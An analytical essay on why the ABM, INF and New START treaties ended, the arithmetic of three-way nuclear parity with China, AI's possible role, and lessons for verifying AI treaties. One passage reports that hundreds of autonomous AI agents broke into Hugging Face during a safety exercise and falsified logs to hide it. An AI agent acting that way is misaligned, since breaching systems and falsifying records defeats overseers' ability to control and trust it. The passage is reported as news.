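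The difficulty can be made exact. Let *U*, *R* and *C* be the number of warheads that a treaty would allow the United States, Russia and China. Suppose that Washington wants to match both rivals together, because it might have to fight both, and that Moscow insists on equality with Washington:

- American demand: *U* ≥ *R* + *C*
- Russian demand: *R* ≥ *U*

Since *R* is at least *U*, and *U* is at least *R* + *C*, *R* must be at least *R* + *C*. Subtracting *R* from both sides leaves *C* ≤ 0, so the two demands are compatible only if China has no warheads.

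The United States cannot match China and Russia combined if Russia insists on matching the United States. If China has 600 warheads and Russia has 1,550, the United States needs 2,150. Russia then raises its own force to 2,150, so the United States needs 2,750. Each round adds another 600, even if China never builds another warhead. If the United States sought to match Russia's force plus only half of China's, each round would add 300, but the demands would still be incompatible.

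Russia's wish to count Britain and France makes the problem worse. If *B* and *F* are their forces, Moscow's demand becomes *R* ≥ *U* + *B* + *F*. Combined with the American demand, this gives *C* + *B* + *F* ≤ 0, but China, Britain and France together have about 1,135 warheads in their stockpiles. Even if China were left out, an American demand for simple equality with Russia would require Britain and France to disarm.

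The American demand is an assumption. Washington has not announced such a formula, and many who want a larger force because of China want only a modest increase. But the algebra shows that no set of numbers can satisfy these demands, so the parties would have to change them.

**Unequal ceilings.** If Russia accepted 70 per cent of the American level, the United States could have 2,000 warheads, Russia 1,400 and China 600. This would exactly meet the American demand to match the other two combined. Moscow would want something in return, as Japan did in 1922, and equality with the United States has been a matter of status as well as security for Russia. China might also object to permanent inferiority.

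A common ceiling of 700 launchers would treat China as an equal and leave it some room to grow, since it has about 547 launchers for its long-range land-based and submarine-launched missiles. Satellites could do most of the checking, which would avoid much of the trade-off between transparency and security. But the United States would have 700 launchers against as many as 1,400 Russian and Chinese ones. It would have to give up on matching its two rivals combined, and it would have to worry about how many warheads each missile carried.

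**Trading defence for offence.** In the earlier example, removing the 44 interceptors cut the force a small nuclear power needed from 310 warheads to 200. American limits on Golden Dome could therefore make it easier for China to stop building, and would address Russia's main complaint. This is the most promising of the three trades because it gives Beijing and Moscow something they have asked for. However, it would also require the largest concession from the current American administration, and limits on armed satellites would be hard to verify.

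These ideas would work best if governments stopped comparing the sizes of their arsenals and asked only whether enough of their own weapons would survive an attack. Three countries can all have a secure second-strike capability at once, but they cannot each have as many weapons as the other two combined.

Just Security suggests a more forceful approach, in which the United States first deploys more weapons to give China a reason to negotiate, as NATO did with the Soviet Union before the INF Treaty. One risk is that Russia would build more weapons too if it still insisted on equality.

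### How well the theories explain the endings

| Theory | ABM Treaty, 2002 | INF Treaty, 2019 | New START, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared interest in avoiding war | Does not explain it | Does not explain it | Explains why both sides kept roughly to the limits, but not why they failed to replace them |
| Gray's paradox | Poor fit, since relations were good | Good fit | Good fit |
| Treaties as competition | Very good fit | Good fit | Explains American reluctance better than the end of inspections |
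| Transparency against security | Does not explain it | Partial fit | Good fit for the end of inspections |
| Three-party problem | Partial fit, since the threat came from other countries | Good fit for the American exit | Good fit for the lack of a successor |

The ABM Treaty is the hardest case for Gray because the United States described its relations with Russia as cooperative when it withdrew. Gray's supporters could say that good relations had made the treaty unnecessary, but then his theory would fit almost any ending: treaties would be expected to end when relations are bad, because rivals will not cooperate, and when relations are good, because nobody needs them. Competition explains the case much more easily, since the United States wanted a weapon that the treaty prohibited.

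Coe and Vaynman's theory does not explain the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, because neither cheating nor inspections caused it. The theory better explains Russia's cheating on the INF Treaty, because Russia began its secret missile programme after inspections had ended, and slow detection makes cheating worthwhile. However, even if inspections had continued, they might not have caught the missile, because they were limited to declared sites.

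New START is a better test, because Coe and Vaynman published their theory before inspections stopped. Their theory implies that a country that comes to fear attack will close its bases to inspectors, but may keep to a loose limit that the other side can roughly check by satellite. Russia did this in 2022 and 2023. But Russian officials were also withholding inspections to get concessions on Ukraine, so the prediction may have come true for a reason other than fear of attack.

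The three-party problem explains why a successor to New START would be difficult, but not why the United States and Russia failed to negotiate one before China's build-up became public in 2021. Disputes over missile defence and shorter-range weapons better explain that earlier failure.

None of these five theories relies on AI to explain why the treaties ended. This is only weak evidence that the treaties would have ended without AI, because five theories together can explain a great deal after the fact. The theories are also consistent with AI having had an effect. In Coe and Vaynman's model, for instance, better tracking of mobile missiles would make cheating easier to catch but could also make the missiles easier to destroy.

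## Evidence on whether AI helped end the treaties

No government had to leave a treaty to use AI. The United States left the ABM Treaty to build defences the treaty banned, but none of the nuclear treaties stopped either side from using software to search satellite images or plan attacks. If AI damaged the treaties, it did so indirectly, by making a government fear for its own missiles or by worsening a wider rivalry until talks became impossible. The dates, the official statements and the technology itself give some evidence about whether that happened.

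### When AI entered military planning

Serious military planning for modern AI began around 2017, with the Pentagon's Project Maven and China's national AI strategy. Several of the decisions that undid the treaties came earlier.

| Decision | Date | State of AI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| American exit from the ABM Treaty | December 2001 | 11 years before the breakthrough in deep learning |
| Russia's secret work on the 9M729 missile | Mid-2000s, with tests by 2008 | At least four years before the breakthrough |
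| China's decision on the size of its new force | 2015–16, by Zhang's dating | A year or two before Project Maven |
| American decision to leave the INF Treaty | October 2018 | A year after Project Maven |
| China's start on the desert silos | About 2020 | Three years after Project Maven |
| Russia's refusal to resume New START inspections | August 2022 | Three months before ChatGPT |
| Russia's suspension of New START | February 2023 | Three months after ChatGPT |

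Only the first two decisions came too early for modern AI to have mattered. Nuclear planners had tried older kinds of AI before any of the decisions. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (RAND, 2018) describes an American project of the 1980s that tried to speed up nuclear targeting with AI, partly because Soviet missiles had become mobile. The United States and the Soviet Union still went on to sign START I.

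The later dates are weak evidence by themselves. Project Maven began by sorting drone footage from the war against Islamic State, which gave little reason to give up a treaty on land-based missiles a year later. By 2023 AI was a more plausible worry, and Putin had been aware of it since at least September 2017, when he told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

### What the governments said

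None of the main official statements mentions AI. The American notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty cited terrorists, hostile states and the spread of long-range missiles. Trump's INF statement of February 2019 cited only Russia's banned missile, but a White House fact sheet added that China and Iran each had more than 1,000 missiles of the range the treaty prohibited. When the withdrawal took effect that August, according to the Arms Control Association, China's Foreign Ministry said Washington's real aim was to seek a military edge, but the ministry did not mention AI either.

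The fullest evidence on New START is Putin's speech of 21 February 2023. In the rough live translation in Rev's *Putin Gives Annual Address to Russia Transcript*, he claims that NATO specialists helped Ukraine guide drones to Russian bomber bases, and calls it absurd that NATO then wanted inspectors let in. Drones are the newest technology he complains about, and he says people directed them. Interfax's short *Russia suspends participation in New START, not withdrawing from it* reports that he denied any link between the treaty and the war in Ukraine, but in the full speech he is mocking Western governments for denying it.

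The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Russia Suspends START Treaty* gives a longer list of complaints. The ministry accused Washington of removing more than 100 launchers and bombers from the treaty's count by renaming them or converting them in ways Russia could not check. It also complained that American missile defences kept growing and that sanctions made it harder for Russians to carry out inspections in the United States. The ministry did not mention AI, and it probably would have if AI had worried officials much, since its list included details as small as the renaming of launchers.

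In his Geneva speech of 6 February 2026, according to the Conference on Disarmament's text, Thomas DiNanno objected to China's buildup, the Russian weapons that New START left out, a nuclear weapon that Russia was developing to attack satellites, Moscow's alliance with North Korea, and Russian help with China's supply of weapons material. He did not include AI among these objections. *From Treaty to Uncertainty* (Ibrahim, 2026) attributes the treaty's lapse to the war in Ukraine, Russia's new weapons and China's growth, and does not cite AI as a cause.

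Official reasons can mislead, partly because the treaties required a grave reason for leaving. *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty* (2023), from the Polish research institute PISM, interpreted the suspension as a threat of an arms race meant to force concessions over Ukraine. A government that thinks its missiles are easy to find also has a good reason not to say so, because admitting it might encourage an attack.

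That last reason is more convincing for China than for Russia. Moscow has complained for more than twenty years that American interceptors might make its missiles worthless, which is also an admission of weakness. If it had feared AI in the same way, it would probably have said so. Beijing says so little about its nuclear forces that its silence about AI is much weaker evidence.

### How AI could make small forces grow

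In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that countries had protected their nuclear weapons mainly by hardening or hiding them, and that computers were undermining both methods. They estimated that a warhead from an American submarine had a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and an 80 per cent chance by 2017. That improvement came from better accuracy and did not need AI. Against mobile missiles and submarines, they expected gains from more and sharper sensors and from faster data processing, and AI helps mostly with the processing.

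Suppose an attacker can destroy a share *p* of a small nuclear force before its owner fires it. A country that wants *S* weapons left afterwards must start with *S*/(1 − *p*). To keep 20, it needs 40 weapons when *p* is 50 per cent, 200 when *p* is 90 per cent and 400 when *p* is 95 per cent. The rise from 90 to 95 per cent doubles the force it needs. A country that already expects to lose most of its missiles therefore has reason to worry about even a slight improvement in its opponent's ability to find them.

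Geist and Lohn pointed out that AI can have this effect even if it does not work, as long as a government believes it does. Two years before China began building its desert silos, they wrote that Russia and China already seemed to suspect the United States of using AI for this purpose.

### What Chinese researchers fear

Chinese researchers have since written a good deal about this danger. In November 2026 The New York Times published a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies by civilian and military researchers. Stanciuc's *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (2026) and La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) summarise it. Some of the military researchers doubt that China's arsenal would survive an American strike guided by AI. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences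 in Beijing wrote that AI could cut the time the United States takes to make a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, also found that Chinese experts worry AI would improve counterforce by detecting targets, sorting data and speeding up decisions.

These are researchers' opinions, and the New York Times review includes no official statement from Beijing. Some of the researchers may have an interest in making the American threat look large. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that Chinese experts often cite China's lag behind the United States as a reason to spend more on military AI. China's armed forces also want AI, which Yuan (2026) describes as critical to their plans for "intelligentised" warfare, from reconnaissance to autonomous weapons. Still, a hundred studies are hard to dismiss as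 lobbying, and Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that China does expect AI to make its missiles much harder to protect.

### Can AI find a missile launcher?

A rough calculation shows how much a 90-second decision would help against a missile on a lorry. Suppose American satellites spot a launcher and then lose it. It drives off at 60 km an hour in an unknown direction, and a warhead can wreck it from 3 km away. After *t* minutes the launcher could be anywhere within *t* km of where it was last seen, so covering that area takes about (*t*/3)² warheads.

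| Decision time | Missile's flight time | Total | Warheads needed for one launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 45 minutes | 225 |
| 90 seconds | 30 minutes | 31.5 minutes | 110 |
| 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 25 minutes | 69 |
| 90 seconds | 10 minutes | 11.5 minutes | 15 |

The quicker decision greatly reduces the number of warheads needed, especially if the missile comes from a nearby submarine. But even in the best case, attacking all 132 of China's long-range road launchers would take about 2,000 warheads, more than New START let the United States deploy. Real launchers have to keep to roads, which would reduce that number, but they can also hide in tunnels, which would make the attack harder.

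If sensors can track a launcher until the weapon arrives and steer the weapon in flight, one warhead might be enough to destroy it. This would require nearly continuous coverage and software that can pick out a launcher from ordinary traffic. Suppose the software examines a million lorries and the 132 launchers. It recognises 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags one lorry in a thousand. The attacker then has about 1,125 targets, of which 1,000 are ordinary lorries. Cutting the error rate to one in ten thousand leaves about 225 targets, few enough for the United States to attack. AI could plausibly deliver an improvement of this kind.

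Seven launchers would still escape. In the earlier example, 44 interceptors could engage 11 warheads, so American planners might hope to stop most of what those seven fired. Chinese planners therefore have to consider AI and missile defence together, because the two combined might leave them too few weapons to retaliate with, even if either one alone would leave them enough.

Searching for submarines is different because seawater blocks radar and light, so the searcher has to rely mostly on sound. AI can help pick out a faint engine in a noisy sea, but only if the sound reaches a microphone.

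Sceptics reply that hiding will improve as well. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Geist argued that AI may help the side that deceives more than the side that searches. A country can put out decoys, imitate a launcher's radio signals, and use AI to work out which movements would confuse the other side's software. In *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubted that AI would soon make any government confident enough to try a disarming strike. Two Chinese military institutes inadvertently supported the sceptics in 2026 when they warned that AI could amplify false data, since the same flaw would affect an American system searching for Chinese missiles.

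The sceptics have a strong case about deterrence. An American president would need to be nearly certain of finding every launcher, and deception makes that very hard. AI has improved quickly since both works appeared, so the sceptics' doubts about the software may become outdated, but better software does not shorten a missile's flight. The New York Times review contains no proof that AI can already locate China's mobile or hidden missiles, though the United States would probably keep such a system secret if it had one.

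The sceptics' argument is less reassuring, however, to a government deciding whether its arsenal is large enough. Doubts might stop an American president from attacking, but Chinese planners cannot rely on those doubts and may build more missiles just in case.

### Chip controls and the 2024 suspension

AI could also have hurt arms control through trade restrictions, even without helping anyone find missiles. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train AI. The US Commerce Department justified the controls partly by saying that such chips could help China develop weapons of mass destruction and speed up its military decisions. If Beijing broke off nuclear talks because of these controls, competition over AI would have blocked arms control before AI had threatened any missiles.

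American and Chinese officials held a rare round of arms control talks on 6 November 2023. On 17 July 2024 a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said there would be no second round for the time being because of American arms sales to Taiwan. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists the packages Washington had approved since the talks, including $300 million of aircraft parts and $360 million of drones and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target. Congress had also set aside $2 billion to help Taiwan buy weapons.

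Lin did not name chip controls or any other trade restriction, and only one vague phrase in his remarks could cover them. In the fuller quotation in DeCamp's *China Stops Arms Control Talks With the US Over Arms Sales* (2024), he said the United States had also "done things that severely undermine China's core interests". The state newspaper China Daily, in Asia News Network's *Beijing suspends arms control consultations with US* (2024), called these "a series of actions" without listing them. They could include chip controls, because China's 2011 white paper on peaceful development counts the conditions for economic development as a core interest. But "core interests" usually refers to Taiwan and other questions of sovereignty.

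The timing also makes chip controls an unlikely cause. The United States tightened them on 17 October 2023, and Chinese officials came to the arms control talks less than three weeks later. If China had seen the controls as a reason to refuse talks, it would probably have refused these. The timing also slightly weakens the Taiwan explanation, since Washington had offered Taiwan $80 million in military financing that August, but arms sales and aid to Taiwan grew much larger over the following months.

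Technology rivalry may still be an obstacle even if Beijing never cites it. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, explains that Chinese and American officials mean different things by "strategic stability". American specialists use the term for a condition of the two nuclear forces, while Chinese leaders use it for the state of the whole relationship, which they see as depending above all on whether Washington accepts China's political system and respects its core interests. Chinese officials increasingly want to settle the political relationship before they discuss nuclear weapons.

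If Zhao is right, any serious dispute can hold up nuclear talks, and the dispute over AI is one of the most serious. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security told The New York Times that the American lead in advanced chips adds to Beijing's worries about its missiles. Beijing might one day ask for looser chip controls in exchange for talks, much as Moscow used inspections to seek concessions on Ukraine, but there is no public evidence that Beijing has done so.

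### The old treaties and the next one

AI had no part in the end of the ABM Treaty or in Russia's violation of the INF Treaty. It almost certainly had no part in the American withdrawal from the INF Treaty either, because the Russian violation, China's missiles and John Bolton's influence explain that decision well. AI probably made no difference to Russia's suspension of New START. The suspension came late enough for AI to have mattered, but the war in Ukraine accounts for its timing and stated reasons.

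AI's effect on China is less certain. AI probably played no part in the original decision to build a larger force if that decision dates from 2015–16, but fear of AI may have made Chinese planners more willing to build so many silos a few years later. If it did, AI contributed slightly to the lack of a successor to New START, because China's expansion is a major reason Washington did not want another treaty with Russia alone. This is the best remaining argument that AI played a part, but nobody has shown that any particular silo or warhead was a response to AI. Beijing had also rejected three-way talks during Trump's first term, before the silos became public.

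AI could easily hinder the next treaty even though it did not end the old ones. A cap has to be safe for as long as the treaty lasts, and New START lasted 15 years. Suppose China agreed to stay at 620 warheads and wanted 20 to survive an attack. By the formula above, it could accept the cap only if it were confident the United States would never be able to destroy more than about 97 per cent of them. A cautious official might have accepted that in 2010, but it is much harder to accept when nobody knows what AI will be able to find in 2041. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that The New York Times also concluded that this fear could make China less open to limits.

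Russia has less to fear because its force is much larger. If an attacker destroyed 97 per cent of 1,550 deployed warheads, about 46 would be left. But Russia would want more if it expected Golden Dome to stop some of them, so AI could make Moscow more insistent on limits on missile defence.

AI might also cause false alarms, help attackers break into command systems or make compliance easier to check. But the most direct threat to a new cap is AI's effect on how many weapons China thinks it needs. A shorter treaty would make that problem easier to manage. Under the five-year agreement Albertson proposes, each government would only have to guess how well the other could search for its weapons five years from now, and could leave the agreement if it guessed wrong.

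## Agreements on AI compared with the nuclear record

The United States and China have reached three understandings about AI since November 2024. They agreed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and that the two governments should discuss AI and warn each other of serious incidents. According to the United States, they also agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions. In November 2026 both joined Russia in promising to talk about nuclear risks. None of this limits the number of weapons or the power of AI systems, but the first nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow set no such limits on weapons either.

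### Human control of nuclear weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. They affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. China's official summary included the same point. China had never taken this position before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

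Both governments gave up little by making the promise, since neither had shown any wish to let a computer launch nuclear weapons by itself. The promise also does not address most of what Chinese military researchers fear. If American software found China's mobile launchers and the president approved a list of targets within 90 seconds, the United States would not have broken the promise, because a human would have made the decision.

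The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019) that many military AI systems will have accidents nobody foresaw, and that assurances of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate against them. Someone with 90 seconds to check a machine's warning can do little more than decide whether to believe it.

### The AI dialogue and incident channel

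Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 led to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced both in a few sentences and said the next round of talks was due in November. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), closely matches Xinhua's announcement but uses President Donald Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

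Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that the United States and China expected to compare methods of testing advanced AI models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The channel is the more practical half of the agreement, because the incidents it is meant for have already begun. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. If agents like these broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing might mistake the accident for an American attack. A quick message through the channel could help, though Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe it.

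Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Two days before the leaders met again in November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

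Trump ruled out going much further. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he told reporters that the United States led China by at least a year and meant to stay ahead, so it would not be "putting on brakes".

### Humans in major military decisions

The broadest of the three understandings has the least evidence behind it. On 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two descriptions he gave of the agreement. One was that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and the other was that no major military operation would begin without a human. A drone that chose its own targets during a battle would break the first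 rule but might comply with the second.

The Chinese account supports neither version directly. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for AI always to remain under human control, but he was speaking of AI's safety risks in general and did not mention military decisions. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least some minimal limits. 張 (2026) reported in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* that Trump, when asked what the minimum was, said they had not discussed definitions. The two presidents probably discussed the subject, but there is no published text that either government could accuse the other of breaking.

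### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November Trump and Xi also met President Vladimir Putin for 80 minutes, the first time the leaders of the three countries had met together. Their "Declaration toward Peace", printed in Global Times' *Full text* (2026), has four points. The first three cover reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum and the International Criminal Court, which has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

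The declaration sets no limits, gives no date or format for the dialogue, and does not mention AI. Putin acknowledged that the goals were not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The same three governments had promised more in January 2022, in a joint statement with Britain and France that TASS published in full. In it, the five countries also repeated their commitment to negotiate on disarmament and declared that their weapons were not aimed at one another. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the five have held regular nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

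Eurasia Review's *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START* defends the Shenzhen meeting by comparing it with February, when New START had just expired and the three countries had no three-way channel. The comparison is fair for the leaders, but their diplomats could already meet in the five-power talks. The article's test is whether the three countries name negotiators at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

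The most interesting news from Shenzhen was outside the declaration. The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. That morning Trump had told Fox News that the Chinese were willing to stop building weapons if the United States gave up 2,000. A cut of that size would reduce the American stockpile from about 3,700 warheads to 1,700, still almost three times China's 620. Trump said this would be hard to do, and he may have garbled or exaggerated what he heard. But if the offer is real, Beijing has said how large a cut it wants, which it had not done in public before.

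A more modest next step would be for the United States, Russia and China to notify one another before launching long-range missiles. Russia already has such agreements with the other two, so only one between the United States and China is missing. China has refused to discuss one, but the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) notes that China voluntarily warned the United States and others before its missile tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. An agreement would therefore commit China to giving the kind of warning it has already given.

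Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START* suggests that Beijing wants the dialogue whether or not it produces results, because talks without verification bring it status and time to enlarge its arsenal. China's record since 2019 makes this suspicion reasonable. That is a reason to judge the dialogue by whether it produces something like launch notices, and Washington gives up little by finding out.

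### The Non-Proliferation Treaty conference

Diplomacy among many more countries did no better in 2026. The 191 parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty meet roughly every five years to review it and try to agree on a final document by consensus. Their conference in New York ended without one on 22 May, the third failure in a row after 2015 and 2022.

The president of the UN nuclear nonproliferation talks, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, said a clause stating that Iran must never acquire nuclear weapons was a very important reason they failed, according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Treaty Talks End Without Deal Amid US-Iran Dispute*. The United States had gone to war with Iran in February, and Iran wanted the document to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Negotiators seeking consensus had also removed a direct call for Washington and Moscow to start talks on a successor to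 New START, as Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reported. The document would therefore not have included that call even if the conference had adopted it.

The treaty is still in force, and the lack of an agreed document does not release anyone from it. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that a single regional dispute also caused the deadlock in 2015 and 2022, and concludes that review conferences should not focus on such disputes. That is good advice, but under a consensus rule any government that cares enough about a regional dispute can block agreement on everything else.

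### The first nuclear steps

The closest nuclear counterparts to the new agreements are the hotline of 1963 and the accidents agreement of 1971. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to send, decode and translate. On 20 June 1963, the two governments signed a memorandum to set up a direct link. Its annex specified a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a backup radio circuit through Tangier, and the teleprinters each side would supply.

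In the accidents agreement, signed on 30 September 1971, each side promised to guard against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. Each also promised to tell the other at once about any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion, and to give notice of test missiles that would fly beyond its own territory towards the other.

| Agreement | Bindingness | Limits | Verification | What came next |
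|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, June 1963 | Signed memorandum | None | None needed beyond testing the line | A ban on all but underground nuclear tests, signed 46 days later |
| Accidents agreement, September 1971 | Signed agreement with no end date | None | None | SALT I and the ABM Treaty, eight months later |
| Human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | Matching official summaries | None on weapons | None | A broader but vaguer understanding two years later |
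| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Matching announcements | None | None | Next round due in November 2026 |
| Humans in major military decisions, November 2026 | No joint text | None on weapons | None | Too early to tell |
| Shenzhen declaration, November 2026 | Joint political statement | None | None | Too early to tell |

The old and new agreements look alike on limits and verification. They differ in legal form, but this may not matter much, since Washington and Moscow largely observed SALT II without ratifying it. The difference in detail is more serious. An officer in 1963 could learn from the memorandum which machine to switch on, but nobody outside the American and Chinese governments knows what their officials should do after an AI accident, and the officials may not know either.

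The small steps on nuclear weapons were early results of negotiations on limits, which probably explains why limits followed so soon. The two sides had been negotiating on nuclear tests since 1958 and on strategic weapons since 1969, and the accidents agreement came out of the strategic arms talks. The last column is therefore weak evidence that small steps lead to large ones. No negotiation on limits is under way now, on AI or on nuclear weapons.

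The United States and China also set up hotlines, between their leaders in 1998 and their defence ministries in 2008, but no arms limits followed. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an AI crisis begins. The balloon episode supports their argument, because a hotline is of little use if one side will not answer.

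### Nuclear treaties as a model for AI

Supporters of AI treaties often start from the nuclear record because it shows that bitter rivals can agree to limit their most powerful technology. Maas draws two encouraging lessons from it: shared norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions support them, and organised groups of experts can persuade governments to accept arms control. Before the ABM Treaty, American and Soviet scientists did much to convince their governments that missile defences were dangerous.

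The earliest attempt at nuclear arms control was the most ambitious. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and would not give up its veto, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

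In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe use this history to think about AI. They find that hard-headed officials took radical ideas for international control seriously, although some of the support was superficial or tactical. Officials may therefore seriously consider a proposal that looks utopian after a shock like Hiroshima, but still be far from reaching an agreement.

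The positions in 1946 were almost the reverse of today's. The country with the lead proposed controls, and the country behind refused because the plan would have left it exposed while the leader kept its bombs. Now the leader refuses to slow down, while China, which is behind, talks about restraint. Li Yan (2026), who directs a technology institute at a Chinese state think tank, quotes Foreign Minister Wang Yi's advice to fit the brakes before taking to the road, and proposes agreed red lines for high-risk behaviour. Beijing may be sincere, but a slowdown would also help it catch up. In both periods, the terms one side could accept looked to the other like a way to settle the race in its rival's favour.

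#### Whether anyone could check

Verification is the most useful part of the nuclear record, because it began modestly. In 1972, SALT I relied entirely on each side's own satellites. Inspectors first watched missiles being destroyed in 1988, under the INF Treaty. Under START I, they could pick a missile at short notice and check that it carried no more warheads than the treaty counted for its type. New START let them check the number declared for that particular missile.

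Mauricio Baker concluded in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on training the largest AI systems would be no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors had managed. These systems are trained on thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Preparation would include developing ways to check what the chips are doing without exposing secrets, and setting up a partial verification system that governments could extend quickly once they wanted to.

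Baker's argument is strong for training and much weaker for finished systems. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and, unlike a missile, can be copied easily. An inspector might confirm that a country had trained no new model above an agreed size without knowing how many copies of an old one were running, or where.

Chip counts also become a less reliable measure of AI ability as training methods improve. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 370 in three years, and inspectors would have to watch far smaller sites. Nuclear inspectors never had this problem on such a scale, because a bomb still needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as it did in 1945.

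A government can order its companies to cooperate with international inspectors. Under the INF Treaty, Soviet inspectors were stationed for years outside a private company's rocket plant in Utah, and the Chemical Weapons Convention opens commercial chemical plants to international inspection. The common objection that companies build the leading AI systems, while governments owned the missiles, is therefore less serious than it looks. Ordering companies to cooperate is politically harder, though, when their products are worth a great deal and the inspectors come from a competitor's country.

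The deeper difficulty is that AI also has civilian uses. A ban on intermediate-range missiles took nothing away from hospitals or banks, but the same AI model might both write software for a bank and look for weaknesses in a power grid. This puts AI among the technologies that governments have found hardest to control.

#### Two recent proposals

The most complete proposal for an AI treaty modelled on nuclear arms control came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival. The group proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that the United States and China lead a coalition to ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. Members would register their larger groups of chips and let the coalition monitor them. The group acknowledged that the political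 will for this did not exist, and Trump's remark about brakes a year later suggests that it still does not.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) borrows from nuclear deterrence. It argues that each great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI, and that fear of sabotage should hold them all back. This needs no treaty, but states would have to know what their rivals were building, and the war over Iran's nuclear programme suggests that attacks can make this harder. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let international inspectors into them since. The attacks damaged the programme but also left outsiders knowing less about what remained.

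### What the collapse of the treaties adds

Most writing that draws lessons for AI from arms control is about how the treaties began, but how they ended is at least as useful to anyone drafting a new one.

**Exit.** A party could leave the ABM or INF treaties with six months' notice and New START with three. Such short notice was tolerable because new missiles take years to build. When the United States left the INF Treaty, it had no land-based missile of the banned range ready to deploy.

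Leaving a limit on AI training could have consequences much sooner than leaving a nuclear treaty. Suppose a country has 100,000 advanced chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and keeps them 40 per cent busy. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second. They would reach a cap of 10²⁴ calculations in about seven hours and 100 times that in 29 days, well within a three-month notice period. A treaty would have to limit the number of chips, or keep them where both sides could shut them down. Neither government is likely to let the other shut down chips that part of its economy depends on.

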